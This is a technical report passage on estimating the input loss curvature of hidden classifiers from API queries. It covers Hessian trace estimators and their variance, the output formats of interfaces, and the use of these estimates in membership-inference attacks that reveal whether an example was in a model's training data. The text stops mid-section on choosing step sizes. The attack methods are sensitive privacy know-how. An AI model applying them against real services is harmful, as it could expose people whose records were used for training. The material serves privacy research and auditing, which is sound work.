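# Estimating input loss curvature from queries alone, and its use in black-box attacks

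## What input loss curvature is and what a hidden model lets an outsider measure

Input loss curvature measures how quickly the slope of a machine-learning model's error changes as its input changes. Curvature is low around a photograph that a classifier recognises by a wide margin, and small changes to the pixels barely affect the error. It is usually higher around a photograph near the border between two classes. Curvature matters for privacy because it differs, on average, between a model's training examples and other examples of the same kind, so it may reveal who or what was in the training data.

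Computing input loss curvature directly requires access to the model's parameters, which companies usually keep hidden when they sell a model through an API (an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs). An outsider can still estimate the curvature by sending slightly shifted inputs and combining the outputs. In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024) used such estimates to attack the privacy of training data.

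### Loss, gradient, Hessian and trace

A classifier with C classes takes an input x made of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where y is the true class. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01; at 0.6 it is 0.51.

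The gradient g of the loss with respect to the input is a list of n slopes, one per pixel value. The Hessian H is the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives, whose entries give the rate at which each slope changes as each coordinate moves. For a small shift d,

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g'd + ½ d'Hd.

When d has length one, d'Hd is the curvature along d. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions, and their sum is the trace, tr(H), which is also the sum of H's diagonal entries. The trace divided by n is the average curvature over all directions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072, so H has about 9.4 million entries, which the trace summarises in one number. *Curvature Clues* defines input loss curvature as this trace, and the term has that meaning in this report.

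Other papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) estimates tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues, to measure the size of the curvature regardless of its sign. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) refers to absolute eigenvalues and writes tr(H), but it too computes tr(H²). *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries, which equals tr(H²) for a symmetric matrix. A Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 has the same trace as one with ten eigenvalues of 1, but tr(H²) is 100 for the first and 10 for the second. Anyone checking an audit against a published figure therefore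 needs to know whether that figure is tr(H) or tr(H²).

The better-known kind of loss curvature is measured with respect to the model's weights, usually averaged over many training examples. Researchers study it mainly to understand why some trained networks generalize well. Results about it do not necessarily apply to input curvature. According to *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), single memorized examples have high curvature in weight space, but in directions that vary from example to example. Averaged over many examples, the directions that serve memorization are therefore flatter than those that serve generalization. An outsider who can only query a model can change its input but not its weights.

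### The curvature of a softmax classifier

Many networks combine linear layers with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For these networks, the input Hessian has a closed formula. They are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the logits inside each region are linear functions of the input, z = Jx + b, where the C rows of J are the gradients of the logits.

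Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked out what follows. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is J'(p − e), where e is the vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Now differentiate again. Within the region J does not change, and e never does, so only p varies, and the derivative of the softmax is diag(p) − pp'. Hence

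H = J'(diag(p) − pp')J.

The curvature does not depend on the true label. The loss is −log p_y = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y, and its second term is linear in x, so it has no curvature. All the curvature comes from the first term, the normaliser, which is the same for every class.

Multiplying out the trace gives tr(H) = Σ_i p_i ‖J_i − m‖², where J_i is the gradient of logit i and m is the average of those gradients weighted by p. Curvature is thus the variance of the logit gradients, with each class weighted by its predicted probability, so it cannot be negative. If an estimate for a ReLU network comes out below zero, the cause is noise, too few probe directions in an estimator whose terms can take either sign, or a step that crossed from one linear region into another. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*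 that the borders between these regions make the loss non-convex in the input, even though its Hessian almost everywhere has no negative eigenvalues.

The formula also limits how many directions can be curved. Because the probabilities sum to one, the matrix diag(p) − pp' sends the all-ones vector to p − p = 0, so H has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, reach the same bound for a matrix from information geometry that coincides with H in this setting. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the loss curves along at most 9 of 3,072 perpendicular directions. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, it curves along at most 999. In both cases, a random shift of an image lies almost entirely in flat directions.

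Singla and colleagues also show that H is approximately of rank one, with a single dominant eigenvalue, when there are many classes and the model is confident. An auditor estimating tr(H) still cannot assume that this eigenvalue makes up nearly all of the trace. If 999 of 1,000 classes each have the same tiny probability ε, then to first order in ε the middle matrix diag(p) − pp' has one eigenvalue of 1,000ε and 998 eigenvalues of ε. The large eigenvalue makes up 99.9% of the sum of squared eigenvalues but only about half of the trace. How this carries over to H depends on J.

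With two classes the whole thing fits on one line. Let p be the probability of one class and let s be the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The two logit gradients then lie at distances (1 − p)‖s‖ and p‖s‖ from their weighted average, and

tr(H) = p(1 − p)² ‖s‖² + (1 − p)p² ‖s‖² = p(1 − p) ‖s‖².

If ‖s‖² = 100, the curvature is 0.99 at p = 0.99 and 24 at p = 0.6. The logits are equally sensitive to the input in both cases, so the 24-fold gap comes from confidence alone. Confidently wrong predictions also have low curvature, because the formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p. If the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.01, the curvature is again 0.99, although the loss is 4.6 instead of 0.01.

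For networks with smooth activation functions, the formula has an extra term, the sum over classes of (p_i − e_i) times the Hessian of logit i. Unlike the rest of the formula, this term depends on the label, but it shrinks as the predictions approach the label. For a ReLU network, someone who has the weights can use the closed formula to compute a reference value for a query-based estimate. Singla and colleagues report that the full decomposition for a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier took about 4.2 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

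### What the model's interface has to return

Definitions of "black-box" vary. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) uses the term only for interfaces that return probabilities and hide the logits, and classes methods that need logits as grey-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts even sampling probabilities as grey-box. In this report, black-box access means that an outsider can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see parameters or gradients. This definition leaves open what the outputs contain, which is decisive for estimating curvature.

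| The interface returns | Can an outsider compute the loss? |
|---|---|
| All C logits | Yes, after applying the softmax |
| All C probabilities | Yes, as −log p_y |
| Normalised log-probabilities of the top k classes | Only while the true class stays in the top k at every shifted input |
| Raw logits of the top k classes | No, because the normaliser is unknown |
| The predicted label only | No |

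The closed formula makes one row of this table less restrictive and another more so. Inside a linear region, −log p has the same second derivatives for every class, so if the true class falls off a top-k list, the outsider can get the same curvature from any class that stays on it. This gives the outsider the trace of the true loss's Hessian, though not the loss itself.

Raw top-k logits can't be used to estimate input loss curvature in a piecewise-linear network. The logits are linear within each region, so their second differences there are zero, however many queries are made. All the curvature comes from the normaliser, which interfaces of this kind hide. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) distinguishes them from interfaces that return normalised log-probabilities. A bare label doesn't help either, since it stays constant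 under almost every small shift in the input.

Most commercial image classification interfaces return probabilities, according to *Adapting in the Dark*. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, gives Google's Cloud Vision as an example of an interface that returns top-k scores. Language model interfaces generally reveal less. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), no production model was known to return complete logits, though some returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens each.

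A service can also stop returning log-probabilities. Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro on, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. An auditor should therefore check whether the service still returns a usable score before considering step size or query budget.

### The membership inference game

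The main use of an outsider's curvature estimate is membership inference, which means guessing whether a given example was in a model's training set. In a medical study, knowing that someone's record is in the data can reveal a diagnosis. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define the task as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a member of the training set or a fresh example from the same distribution. The attacker receives that example with its true label, may query the model and draw more data from the distribution, and has to guess how the coin landed.

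An attack computes a score for each example and labels those above a threshold as members. The simplest score is the negative loss, which tends to be higher for members because training lowers the loss on training examples. But some examples are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them. To correct for this, the attacker trains many shadow models on similar data, some with the target example and some without it, and records each model's score on that example. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, fits one Gaussian to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the rest, then compares how likely the real model's score is under each. Its score is the model's confidence p in the true label, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)) so that a Gaussian fits. A curvature attack can use the same procedure with a curvature-based score.

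Two measures of an attack's success are balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the examples are members, and AUROC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect attack. Carlini and colleagues object to both measures. On a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, the plain loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, its most confident guesses of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it detected no members. It succeeded mostly by recognising non-members. They recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR), because an attack that exposes a few people with certainty does more harm than one that does slightly better than chance on everybody.

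The share of an attack's accusations that are correct also depends on how rare members are. If an attack detects 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 98% of its accusations are correct when half the candidates are members, but only 34% are when one in a hundred is. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, make this point with LiRA, which remains the usual benchmark when the attacker can train enough shadow models. LiRA became markedly weaker against models trained with standard measures against overfitting, with thresholds set from shadow models alone, and the examples it flagged at extremely low false positive rates varied considerably between training runs. Citing earlier work, they also note that black-box attacks come close to white-box ones because an example's final loss is the strongest single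 predictor of membership. Loss is therefore a strong alternative to curvature, and it takes much less work to compute.

### Why training examples tend to lie in flatter regions

The two-class formula explains most of why training images have lower curvature than unseen ones. Training raises the model's confidence on the training images, and as p approaches 1, the factor p(1 − p) approaches zero. If p is 0.99 for a training image and 0.6 for a comparable unseen image, the unseen image's curvature is about 24 times higher, even when the logits are equally sensitive to changes in both images.

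Garg and colleagues tracked input loss curvature while training a ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The average curvature around training images rose until about epoch 20, when overfitting set in, and then fell. They argue that early in training, the network is still moving examples to the correct side of the decision boundary, and the loss is very sensitive to the input. Once the examples are there, training keeps widening the gaps between the logits because this lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the softmax saturates and small changes to the input barely affect the loss. Training does not widen the margins of validation images in the same way, and the curvature around them increased throughout.

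*Curvature Clues* reports that at the end of training on ImageNet, test images have higher curvature on average than training images, though the overall distributions overlap. A single image's distribution of curvatures across shadow models also differs depending on whether the models were trained on it. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) derives a similar result for weights, showing that Hessian-based measures of sharpness shrink as the cross-entropy loss falls. Low input curvature may therefore partly reflect low loss.

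The pattern may not extend beyond classifiers. Sule and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and train on a squared error, with no softmax to saturate. The curvature around training images rose during training in these models, and the split between training and validation curvature marked the start of memorization.

### Curvature and memorization

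Earlier work on input loss curvature dealt with adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs altered to fool it) and the choice of small, efficient training sets. Garg and colleagues, who had full access to their models, then proposed it as a measure of memorization that takes less compute than the standard one, Feldman and Zhang's memorization score. An example's score is the probability that the model classifies it correctly when it is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out. Estimating the scores took thousands of trained models.

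Garg and colleagues trained one network, averaged tr(H²) over the epochs, and compared the result with those scores. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity tends to be high for lists of positive numbers, even unrelated ones (two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75). But the match is probably not an artefact, because an earlier curvature measure, taken in one direction at the end of training, reached only 0.17 on the same CIFAR-100 scores. The images also support the link between curvature and memorization. Of the 100 ImageNet training images with the highest curvature in a run without weight decay, 45 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing.

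Memorized examples can have high curvature while members have low curvature, because the two findings come from different comparisons. The first compares training images with each other, and odd or mislabelled ones have higher curvature than typical ones. The second compares models on the same image, where curvature tends to be lower in a model that trained on the image than in one that did not. A single threshold for all images therefore works poorly, and shadow models help.

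*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* proves that, under assumptions about stability, generalization and model bias, an example's memorization score is at most its expected curvature in models trained without it, divided by an upper limit on the loss, plus a constant. The constant contains error terms multiplied by the size of the training set. Memorization scores never exceed 1, so with 50,000 images the bound is informative only if those errors are tiny. The experiments are stronger evidence. Using 1,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet, Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 bins by memorization score and found that the highest curvature in each bin rose roughly linearly with the score, though less so at the extremes. But they plotted tr(H²), while the theorem concerns tr(H). In the two-class case, tr(H²) is the square of tr(H), so a straight line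 in one would be a curve in the other. The trend therefore supports a link between curvature and memorization more than it supports the exact form of the bound.

This evidence applies only partly to an outsider, who can query only the final model. Garg and colleagues relied on curvature averaged over training epochs, and the match with memorization scores weakened when they used single late epochs, particularly without weight decay. Sule and colleagues found a further limit in diffusion models, where average curvature tracked memorization across the training set but the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

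## Formulas that turn loss values into a Hessian trace

An outsider who shifts an input x by a small vector d gets a loss of roughly L(x) + g'd + ½d'Hd. Only the last term depends on the curvature. One query at x gives L(x), which is easy to subtract. The gradient term g'd is harder to remove, and for small shifts it is much larger than the curvature term. If the shift has length 0.01 and the loss has slope 1 and curvature 1 in that direction, the gradient term is 0.01 and the curvature term is 0.00005. Estimators of tr(H) therefore combine the losses at several shifted inputs, called a stencil, so that the gradient term cancels or at least averages out.

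### One coordinate at a time

Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let h be the step size. Raising pixel value i by h adds hg_i + ½h²H_ii to the loss, and lowering it by h adds −hg_i + ½h²H_ii. The gradient terms cancel in the sum, so

[L(x + he_i) − 2L(x) + L(x − he_i)] / h² ≈ H_ii.

Summing these values over all n coordinates gives the trace. L(x) is the same for every coordinate, so it needs to be queried only once, and the total is 2n + 1 queries. That is 6,145 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 301,057 for one of 224 by 224. The method uses no random sampling, so its only errors come from the step size and from rounding or noise in the returned losses.

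The trace is the sum of the loss's second derivatives along any n perpendicular directions, which need not be the pixel axes. In a ten-class ReLU network, the loss curves only within the span of the differences between the logit gradients, which has at most nine dimensions. Someone who knew that span could get the trace from 19 queries. Someone with only query access doesn't know it and usually samples directions at random instead.

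### The symmetric second difference along a random direction

Now replace e_i with a Rademacher vector v, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The same three points give the curvature along v:

[L(x + hv) − 2L(x) + L(x − hv)] / h² ≈ v'Hv = Σ_i H_ii v_i² + Σ_{i≠j} H_ij v_i v_j.

Every v_i² equals 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. In the second sum, each product v_i v_j is +1 as often as −1, so the sum averages to zero. Averaging v'Hv over K random directions gives Hutchinson's estimator (1989), which takes 2K + 1 queries and is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any K.

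All the sampling noise comes from the off-diagonal entries. Each pair i < j contributes 2H_ij v_i v_j, which has variance 4H_ij², and different pairs are uncorrelated. The variance for one direction is therefore

2(‖H‖_F² − Σ_i H_ii²),

where ‖H‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Averaging K independent directions divides it by K.

Directions with normally distributed entries also give an unbiased estimate, but v_i² then varies too, which raises the variance to 2‖H‖_F². In *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2024) studied a loss over 1,001 weights whose Hessian is diagonal, with 500 entries of 1, 500 of −1 and a single 0. Using normally distributed directions, they needed between 1,000 and 10,000 random projections to keep the errors below about 2 to 4. A single Rademacher direction would have given the trace exactly, because its error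 comes only from off-diagonal entries, and this Hessian has none.

Böttcher and Wheeler also propose an alternative to Hutchinson's estimator that averages the two principal curvatures in a random two-dimensional slice of the loss. The sum of these curvatures equals the sum of v'Hv over the two directions that define the slice, so their mean equals the average of v'Hv over two normally distributed probes.

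Input Hessians of image classifiers are usually far from diagonal. In a two-class ReLU network, H = p(1 − p)ss', where s is the gradient of the difference between the logits. If s spreads over thousands of pixels, the diagonal entries contribute only a tiny part of ‖H‖_F². The variance of an estimate from a single direction is then close to 2 tr(H)², so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the trace.

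This figure conflicts with a bound in *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (Skorski, 2020), which states that for matrices without negative eigenvalues, the standard deviation for one Rademacher direction is at most the trace. The 3-by-3 matrix with every entry equal to 1/3 is a counterexample. Its trace is 1, but the variance is 2(1 − 1/3) = 1.33, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.15. The proof misses a factor of two in the variance because it treats v_i v_j and v_j v_i as uncorrelated, although they are the same product. Sample sizes derived from the bound are too small for matrices of this kind, which include the input Hessian of a two-class network. Skorski also writes that all Hessians lack negative eigenvalues, which is false at a saddle point but true for the input Hessian of a ReLU classifier inside a linear region.

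### The one-sided difference

Leaving out the point x − hv saves almost half the queries:

2[L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h² ≈ v'Hv + 2g'v / h.

This takes K + 1 queries for K directions. The estimate is still unbiased because g'v averages to zero, but the gradient term no longer cancels within each direction. For Rademacher vectors, g'v has variance ‖g‖² and is uncorrelated with v'Hv, so the gradient term adds 4‖g‖²/h² to the variance.

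With small steps, the added gradient term makes the estimate too noisy to use. In a two-class ReLU network, ‖g‖² = (1 − p)²‖s‖², where p is the probability of the true class. In the earlier example, with ‖s‖² = 100, p = 0.6 and a trace of 24, ‖g‖² is 16. At h = 0.001, the gradient term then has a standard deviation of 8,000. For a confident prediction with p = 0.99, the standard deviation is still 200, while the trace is 0.99.

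There is a way to keep the K + 1 queries and lose the gradient term, if the network is piecewise linear and the interface returns all C probabilities. Let a_i = log p_i(x + hv) − log p_i(x) be the change in the log-probability of class i. Inside a linear region, a_i equals h times the slope of logit i along v, minus a constant that is the same for every class. By the closed formula for H, v'Hv is the variance of those slopes across classes, weighted by p. The shared constant has no effect on a variance, so

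v'Hv = Σ_i p_i (a_i − ā)² / h², with ā = Σ_i p_i a_i.

The equality is exact for any step that stays inside the region. Rounding also affects the result less than in a second difference, because the formula uses first differences of the log-probabilities. The sampling variance is the same as for the symmetric difference. For a network with smooth activation functions, the formula leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the logits, so it does not estimate tr(H). It also fails if the interface returns only the top few classes.

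### The mixed difference along two directions

The stencil in *Curvature Clues* has four points and two random vectors, u and v:

M = [L(x + hu + hv) − L(x + hu − hv) − L(x − hu + hv) + L(x − hu − hv)] / 4h² ≈ u'Hv.

The L(x) and gradient terms cancel. The two points with a plus sign each contribute ½h²(u + v)'H(u + v), and the two with a minus sign each contribute ½h²(u − v)'H(u − v). The difference between the two pairs' totals is 4h²u'Hv.

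If u and v are independent, u'Hv averages to zero, so averaging M alone gives no information about the trace. Multiplying M by u'v solves this because (u'v)(u'Hv) equals v'(uu')Hv. Since uu' averages to the identity matrix, the product averages to v'Hv over u and then to tr(H) over v. Each pair of vectors needs four new points, so K pairs take 4K queries.

To find the variance for Rademacher vectors, first fix v. The mean square of the product over u is then (n − 2)‖Hv‖² + 2(v'Hv)². Averaging that over v and subtracting tr(H)² gives

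tr(H)² + (n + 2)‖H‖_F² − 4 Σ_i H_ii².

The factor n + 2 makes this estimator far noisier than the symmetric difference. This factor comes from the multiplier u'v, which has mean zero and a standard deviation of √n, or 55 for a CIFAR image. Each term is therefore large and can have either sign, and the trace is the small average of these terms.

For ReLU networks, H has no negative eigenvalues and at most C − 1 positive ones, so ‖H‖_F² is at least tr(H)²/(C − 1). The variance is then at least [1 + (n − 2)/(C − 1)] tr(H)². The standard deviation for one pair of vectors is therefore at least 18 times the trace on CIFAR-10, 5.7 times on CIFAR-100 and 12 times on ImageNet. For the symmetric difference, it is at most 1.4 times the trace on all three datasets.

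### A worked example

A small matrix makes these formulas easy to check by hand. Let H have rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its trace is 6, the squares of its entries sum to 16, and the squares of its diagonal entries sum to 14.

For a Rademacher vector, v'Hv = 6 + 2v_1v_2, which is 8 or 4 with equal probability. Its mean is 6 and its variance is 4, which matches the formula. The product (u'v)(u'Hv) has eight equally likely values: 24, 12, 6, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. These also average 6, but their variance is 60.

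| Estimator | Queries | Variance per direction or pair | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate by coordinate | 2n + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric second difference | 2K + 1 | 2(‖H‖_F² − Σ H_ii²) | 4 |
| One-sided difference | K + 1 | 2(‖H‖_F² − Σ H_ii²) + 4‖g‖²/h² | 404, if ‖g‖ = 1 and h = 0.1 |
| Mixed difference times u'v | 4K | tr(H)² + (n + 2)‖H‖_F² − 4 Σ H_ii² | 60 |

The variances are exact when the loss is quadratic over the range of the shifts. Even with three input dimensions, the mixed difference has 15 times the variance of the symmetric one, and it uses twice as many shifted inputs. Implementers can test their code on the loss ½x'Hx with this matrix before querying a real model. A mean other than 6 indicates a scaling error, and a variance near 60 instead of 4 indicates that the code draws two separate vectors.

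### Why the trace of a general Hessian estimator can go wrong

Much of the literature on zero-order estimation aims to estimate the whole Hessian for use in optimization. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods. With plain finite differences, the number of queries needed to fill in the matrix grows with n². Randomized methods get a rough estimate from a fixed number of queries, such as four for 2SPSA and three for RDSA. When an auditor uses such an estimator unchanged and takes the trace of its output, two of the standard formulas fail in ways that are easy to miss.

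The three-point Stein estimator draws a vector u with normally distributed entries, computes the symmetric second difference along u, and multiplies half of it by the matrix uu' − I. The trace of that matrix is ‖u‖² − n. A Rademacher vector always has ‖u‖² = n, so using Rademacher vectors in this formula gives a trace estimate of zero for every input and every model. With normally distributed vectors, the estimate is correct on average for a quadratic loss, but it depends entirely on chance variation in the length of u. In the 3-by-3 example, its variance with these vectors is 474, compared with 32 for v'Hv.

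The other is the randomized central-difference estimator, which multiplies half the second difference by uu' and omits the −I. Qiu and colleagues point out that it is biased. With normally distributed vectors, its expected trace is n/2 + 1 times the true trace, or 1,537 times for a CIFAR image. The auditor can avoid both problems by averaging v'Hv directly, without building a matrix.

### The published rule and its scale

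Ravikumar and colleagues first estimate the Hessian matrix, as n²Muv' in their Equation 11. Their Algorithm 1 draws v and u on separate lines as Rademacher vectors, takes the trace of the estimated matrix, and averages over iterations. They used ten iterations and h = 0.001. Since the trace of uv' is u'v, each iteration returns n²(u'v)M, which is the mixed-difference estimator multiplied by n².

The factor n² is correct for random vectors of length one. Feng and Wang (2022), in *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators*, prove that if u and v are independent vectors of this kind, then (u'Hv)uv' averages to H/n², so multiplying by n² recovers H. A Rademacher vector has length √n, and each of the two vectors appears twice in the product, so the product is already larger by a factor of n². The published rule multiplies by n² again. With the vectors that Algorithm 1 specifies,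 the score therefore estimates n² tr(H), which is 9.4 million times the trace for a CIFAR image and 22.7 billion times for an ImageNet image.

The surplus factor does not affect the membership attack. Because it is constant, it rescales the target's score and both Gaussians fitted to the shadow models' scores alike, so the likelihood ratio is unchanged. It does matter when comparing scores across image sizes or checking them against a reference value. An auditor can correct this by either dropping n² or switching to vectors of length one. Switching also changes how far a given step size moves the input. On CIFAR, h = 0.001 with a Rademacher vector moves every pixel value by 0.001, a total distance of 0.055, while with a vector of length one the total distance is 0.001.

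The variance is a bigger problem than the scale. On CIFAR-10, the average over ten pairs still has a standard deviation of nearly six times the trace or more, so many scores should be negative even though the true trace of a ReLU network cannot be negative. A single score therefore measures an image's curvature poorly. It may still help an attacker, because the spread of the scores grows with ‖H‖_F, so a score far from zero in either direction suggests high curvature.

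A one-line change in the code would remove most of this noise. If the same vector serves as both u and v, two of the four points coincide with x, and

M = [L(x + 2hv) − 2L(x) + L(x − 2hv)] / (2h)² ≈ v'Hv.

This is the symmetric second difference with step 2h. The multiplier u'v becomes the constant n, so the published score would estimate n³ tr(H) with the low variance of Hutchinson's estimator.

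The paper's text mostly suggests that u and v are separate vectors. Ravikumar and colleagues draw them on different lines, and they say the method needs at least four times as many queries as LiRA, which is consistent with evaluating the loss at four distinct points. But Algorithm 1 also has a line for the loss at the unshifted input, which the collapsed version would use and Equation 11 does not. That line may simply define the function f. Anyone reproducing the results should check the public code before trusting either variance formula. The released shadow models and precomputed scores allow a second check, if the files keep the raw signed values. Scores from a ReLU network should rarely be negative if the method uses one shared vector, but many should be negative if it uses separate vectors.

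### Estimating tr(H²) instead

Squaring M, instead of multiplying it by u'v, turns the four losses in the mixed difference into an estimate of ‖H‖_F². For fixed v, the average of (u'Hv)² over u is ‖Hv‖², and the average of ‖Hv‖² over v is tr(H²), which equals ‖H‖_F². In the 3-by-3 example, u'Hv takes the values 8, 4, 6, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, up to sign, and their squares average 16, which is ‖H‖_F² for that matrix.

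Squaring also removes the noisy multiplier. The standard deviation of M² is at most √8 ≈ 2.8 times tr(H²), regardless of the number of inputs. With the same four queries, a CIFAR-10 auditor can therefore estimate tr(H²) with a relative error of at most 2.8, compared with at least 18 for tr(H). However, random errors in the returned losses no longer average out because their squares are all positive, so they bias the estimate upwards.

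Researchers with access to gradients have mostly measured tr(H²) as well. Garg and Roy give the derivation in *Samples with Low Loss Curvature Improve Data Efficiency*. Applying Hutchinson's estimator to H² gives tr(H²) as the average of v'H'Hv = ‖Hv‖² over random vectors v. The product Hv is approximately [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)]/h, the change in the gradient over a small step divided by h, which avoids computing H itself. Garg and Roy then replaced the random vectors with a single direction, the sign of the gradient, which reduces the computation to two extra backward passes per image.

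In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar and colleagues define curvature as tr(H), but their score averages the same squared gradient differences and so measures tr(H²). They don't divide by h², so the score's scale depends on the step size h. They found their results robust to steps between 0.1 and 0.001 and to averages over 5, 10 or 20 vectors.

How much tr(H²) can vary for a given tr(H) depends on the network. For a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, tr(H²) lies between tr(H)²/9 and tr(H)², so two images with the same trace can differ in tr(H²) by a factor of up to nine. If the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, as it can with smooth activation functions, the trace can be zero even where the loss is curved. Böttcher and Wheeler constructed a saddle with a trace of 0 and a tr(H²) of 1,000.

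*Curvature Clues* contains the one direct comparison between the black-box and white-box versions of the curvature attack. Its black-box attack estimates tr(H) with the mixed-difference rule, while its white-box attack estimates tr(H²) with the gradient-based estimator of Garg and colleagues. With the better of two ways of comparing likelihoods, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 for the black-box attack and 0.74 for the white-box attack. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.93 and 0.95. Ravikumar and colleagues discuss the gap in terms of estimation error, but part of it may arise because one quantity separates members from non-members better than the other. Squared mixed differences would make the comparison fairer, because they estimate tr(H²) without gradients.

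### Perpendicular directions

Independent random directions overlap slightly, so some queries measure the same curvature twice. Feng and Wang avoid this by drawing k random unit vectors that are perpendicular to each other, then independently drawing a second such set. They compute the mixed difference for each of the k² pairs with one vector from each set and combine the results into an estimate of the whole Hessian. To leading order, their bound on the estimate's variance, summed over all entries, is (n²/k² − 1)‖H‖_F², which is zero when k = n. The remainder depends on the step size. The theorems assume a loss with several continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network has only inside a linear region.

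The scheme needs 4k² queries. With k = n, the trace of the result is exact up to step-size error, but a CIFAR image takes 37.7 million queries, and the coordinate method gives the same trace from 6,145. For small k, the scheme gains little over k² independent pairs, even for estimating the full matrix, since those pairs use the same number of queries and by the same bound have almost the same variance, (n² − 1)/k² times ‖H‖_F².

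Perpendicular directions make more sense for the trace if the auditor combines them with the symmetric second difference. Draw k perpendicular vectors of length one, average v'Hv over them, and multiply by n. This takes 2k + 1 queries, and the variance is

[2n/(n + 2)] × (‖H‖_F² − tr(H)²/n) × (n − k) / [k(n − 1)].

In the 3-by-3 example, the variance is 4.8 with one direction, 1.2 with two and 0 with three. Making the directions perpendicular rather than independent multiplies the variance by (n − k)/(n − 1), which is noticeably below 1 only when k is a sizeable share of n. With ten directions on a CIFAR image, the factor is 0.997, so the variance falls by only 0.3%. Perpendicular directions are worth using only if an auditor can make hundreds or thousands of queries per image.

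When all n directions are used, a randomly rotated set can also give a smaller error than the pixel axes. Feng and Wang compared rotated directions with the coordinate axes for estimating gradients, on a function of 500 variables. With a step of 0.1, the error was 0.00028 for the rotated directions and 0.038 for the axes, and the rotated directions were still more accurate at steps of 0.01 and 0.001. Their test function has large third derivatives along individual axes and smaller ones along rotated directions. Rotation should likewise improve the trace estimate when the loss has large fourth derivatives along individual pixel axes, but not when they are spread evenly over all directions.

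## Choosing the step size when outputs are rounded or noisy

The symmetric second difference divides by h². At h = 0.001, this multiplies any error in the returned losses by millions, so the estimate may be mostly rounding error. A larger step reduces the amplification, but the loss departs further from the parabola the formula assumes. A good step size balances these two errors, so it depends on how precisely the interface reports its outputs.

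### Truncation error and noise

Fix a probe direction v and let f(s) = L(x + sv), so that f''(0) = v'Hv. If f has four derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives

f(h) − 2f(0) + f(−h) = h²f''(0) + (h⁴/24)[f''''(a) + f''''(b)]

for some a between 0 and h and some b between −h and 0. Let M4 be an upper limit on the size of f'''' in this range. After division by h², the last term contributes at most M4h²/12, which is the truncation error. If each returned loss is off by up to t, the weights 1, −2 and 1 allow the errors to add up to 4t, so

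error ≤ M4h²/12 + 4t/h².

The derivative of this bound, M4h/6 − 8t/h³, is zero at

h* = (48t/M4)^(1/4).

Both terms then equal √(M4t/3), so the smallest bound is 2√(M4t/3). *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives a general formula for the best step, which reduces to the step used here when the weights are 1, −2 and 1.

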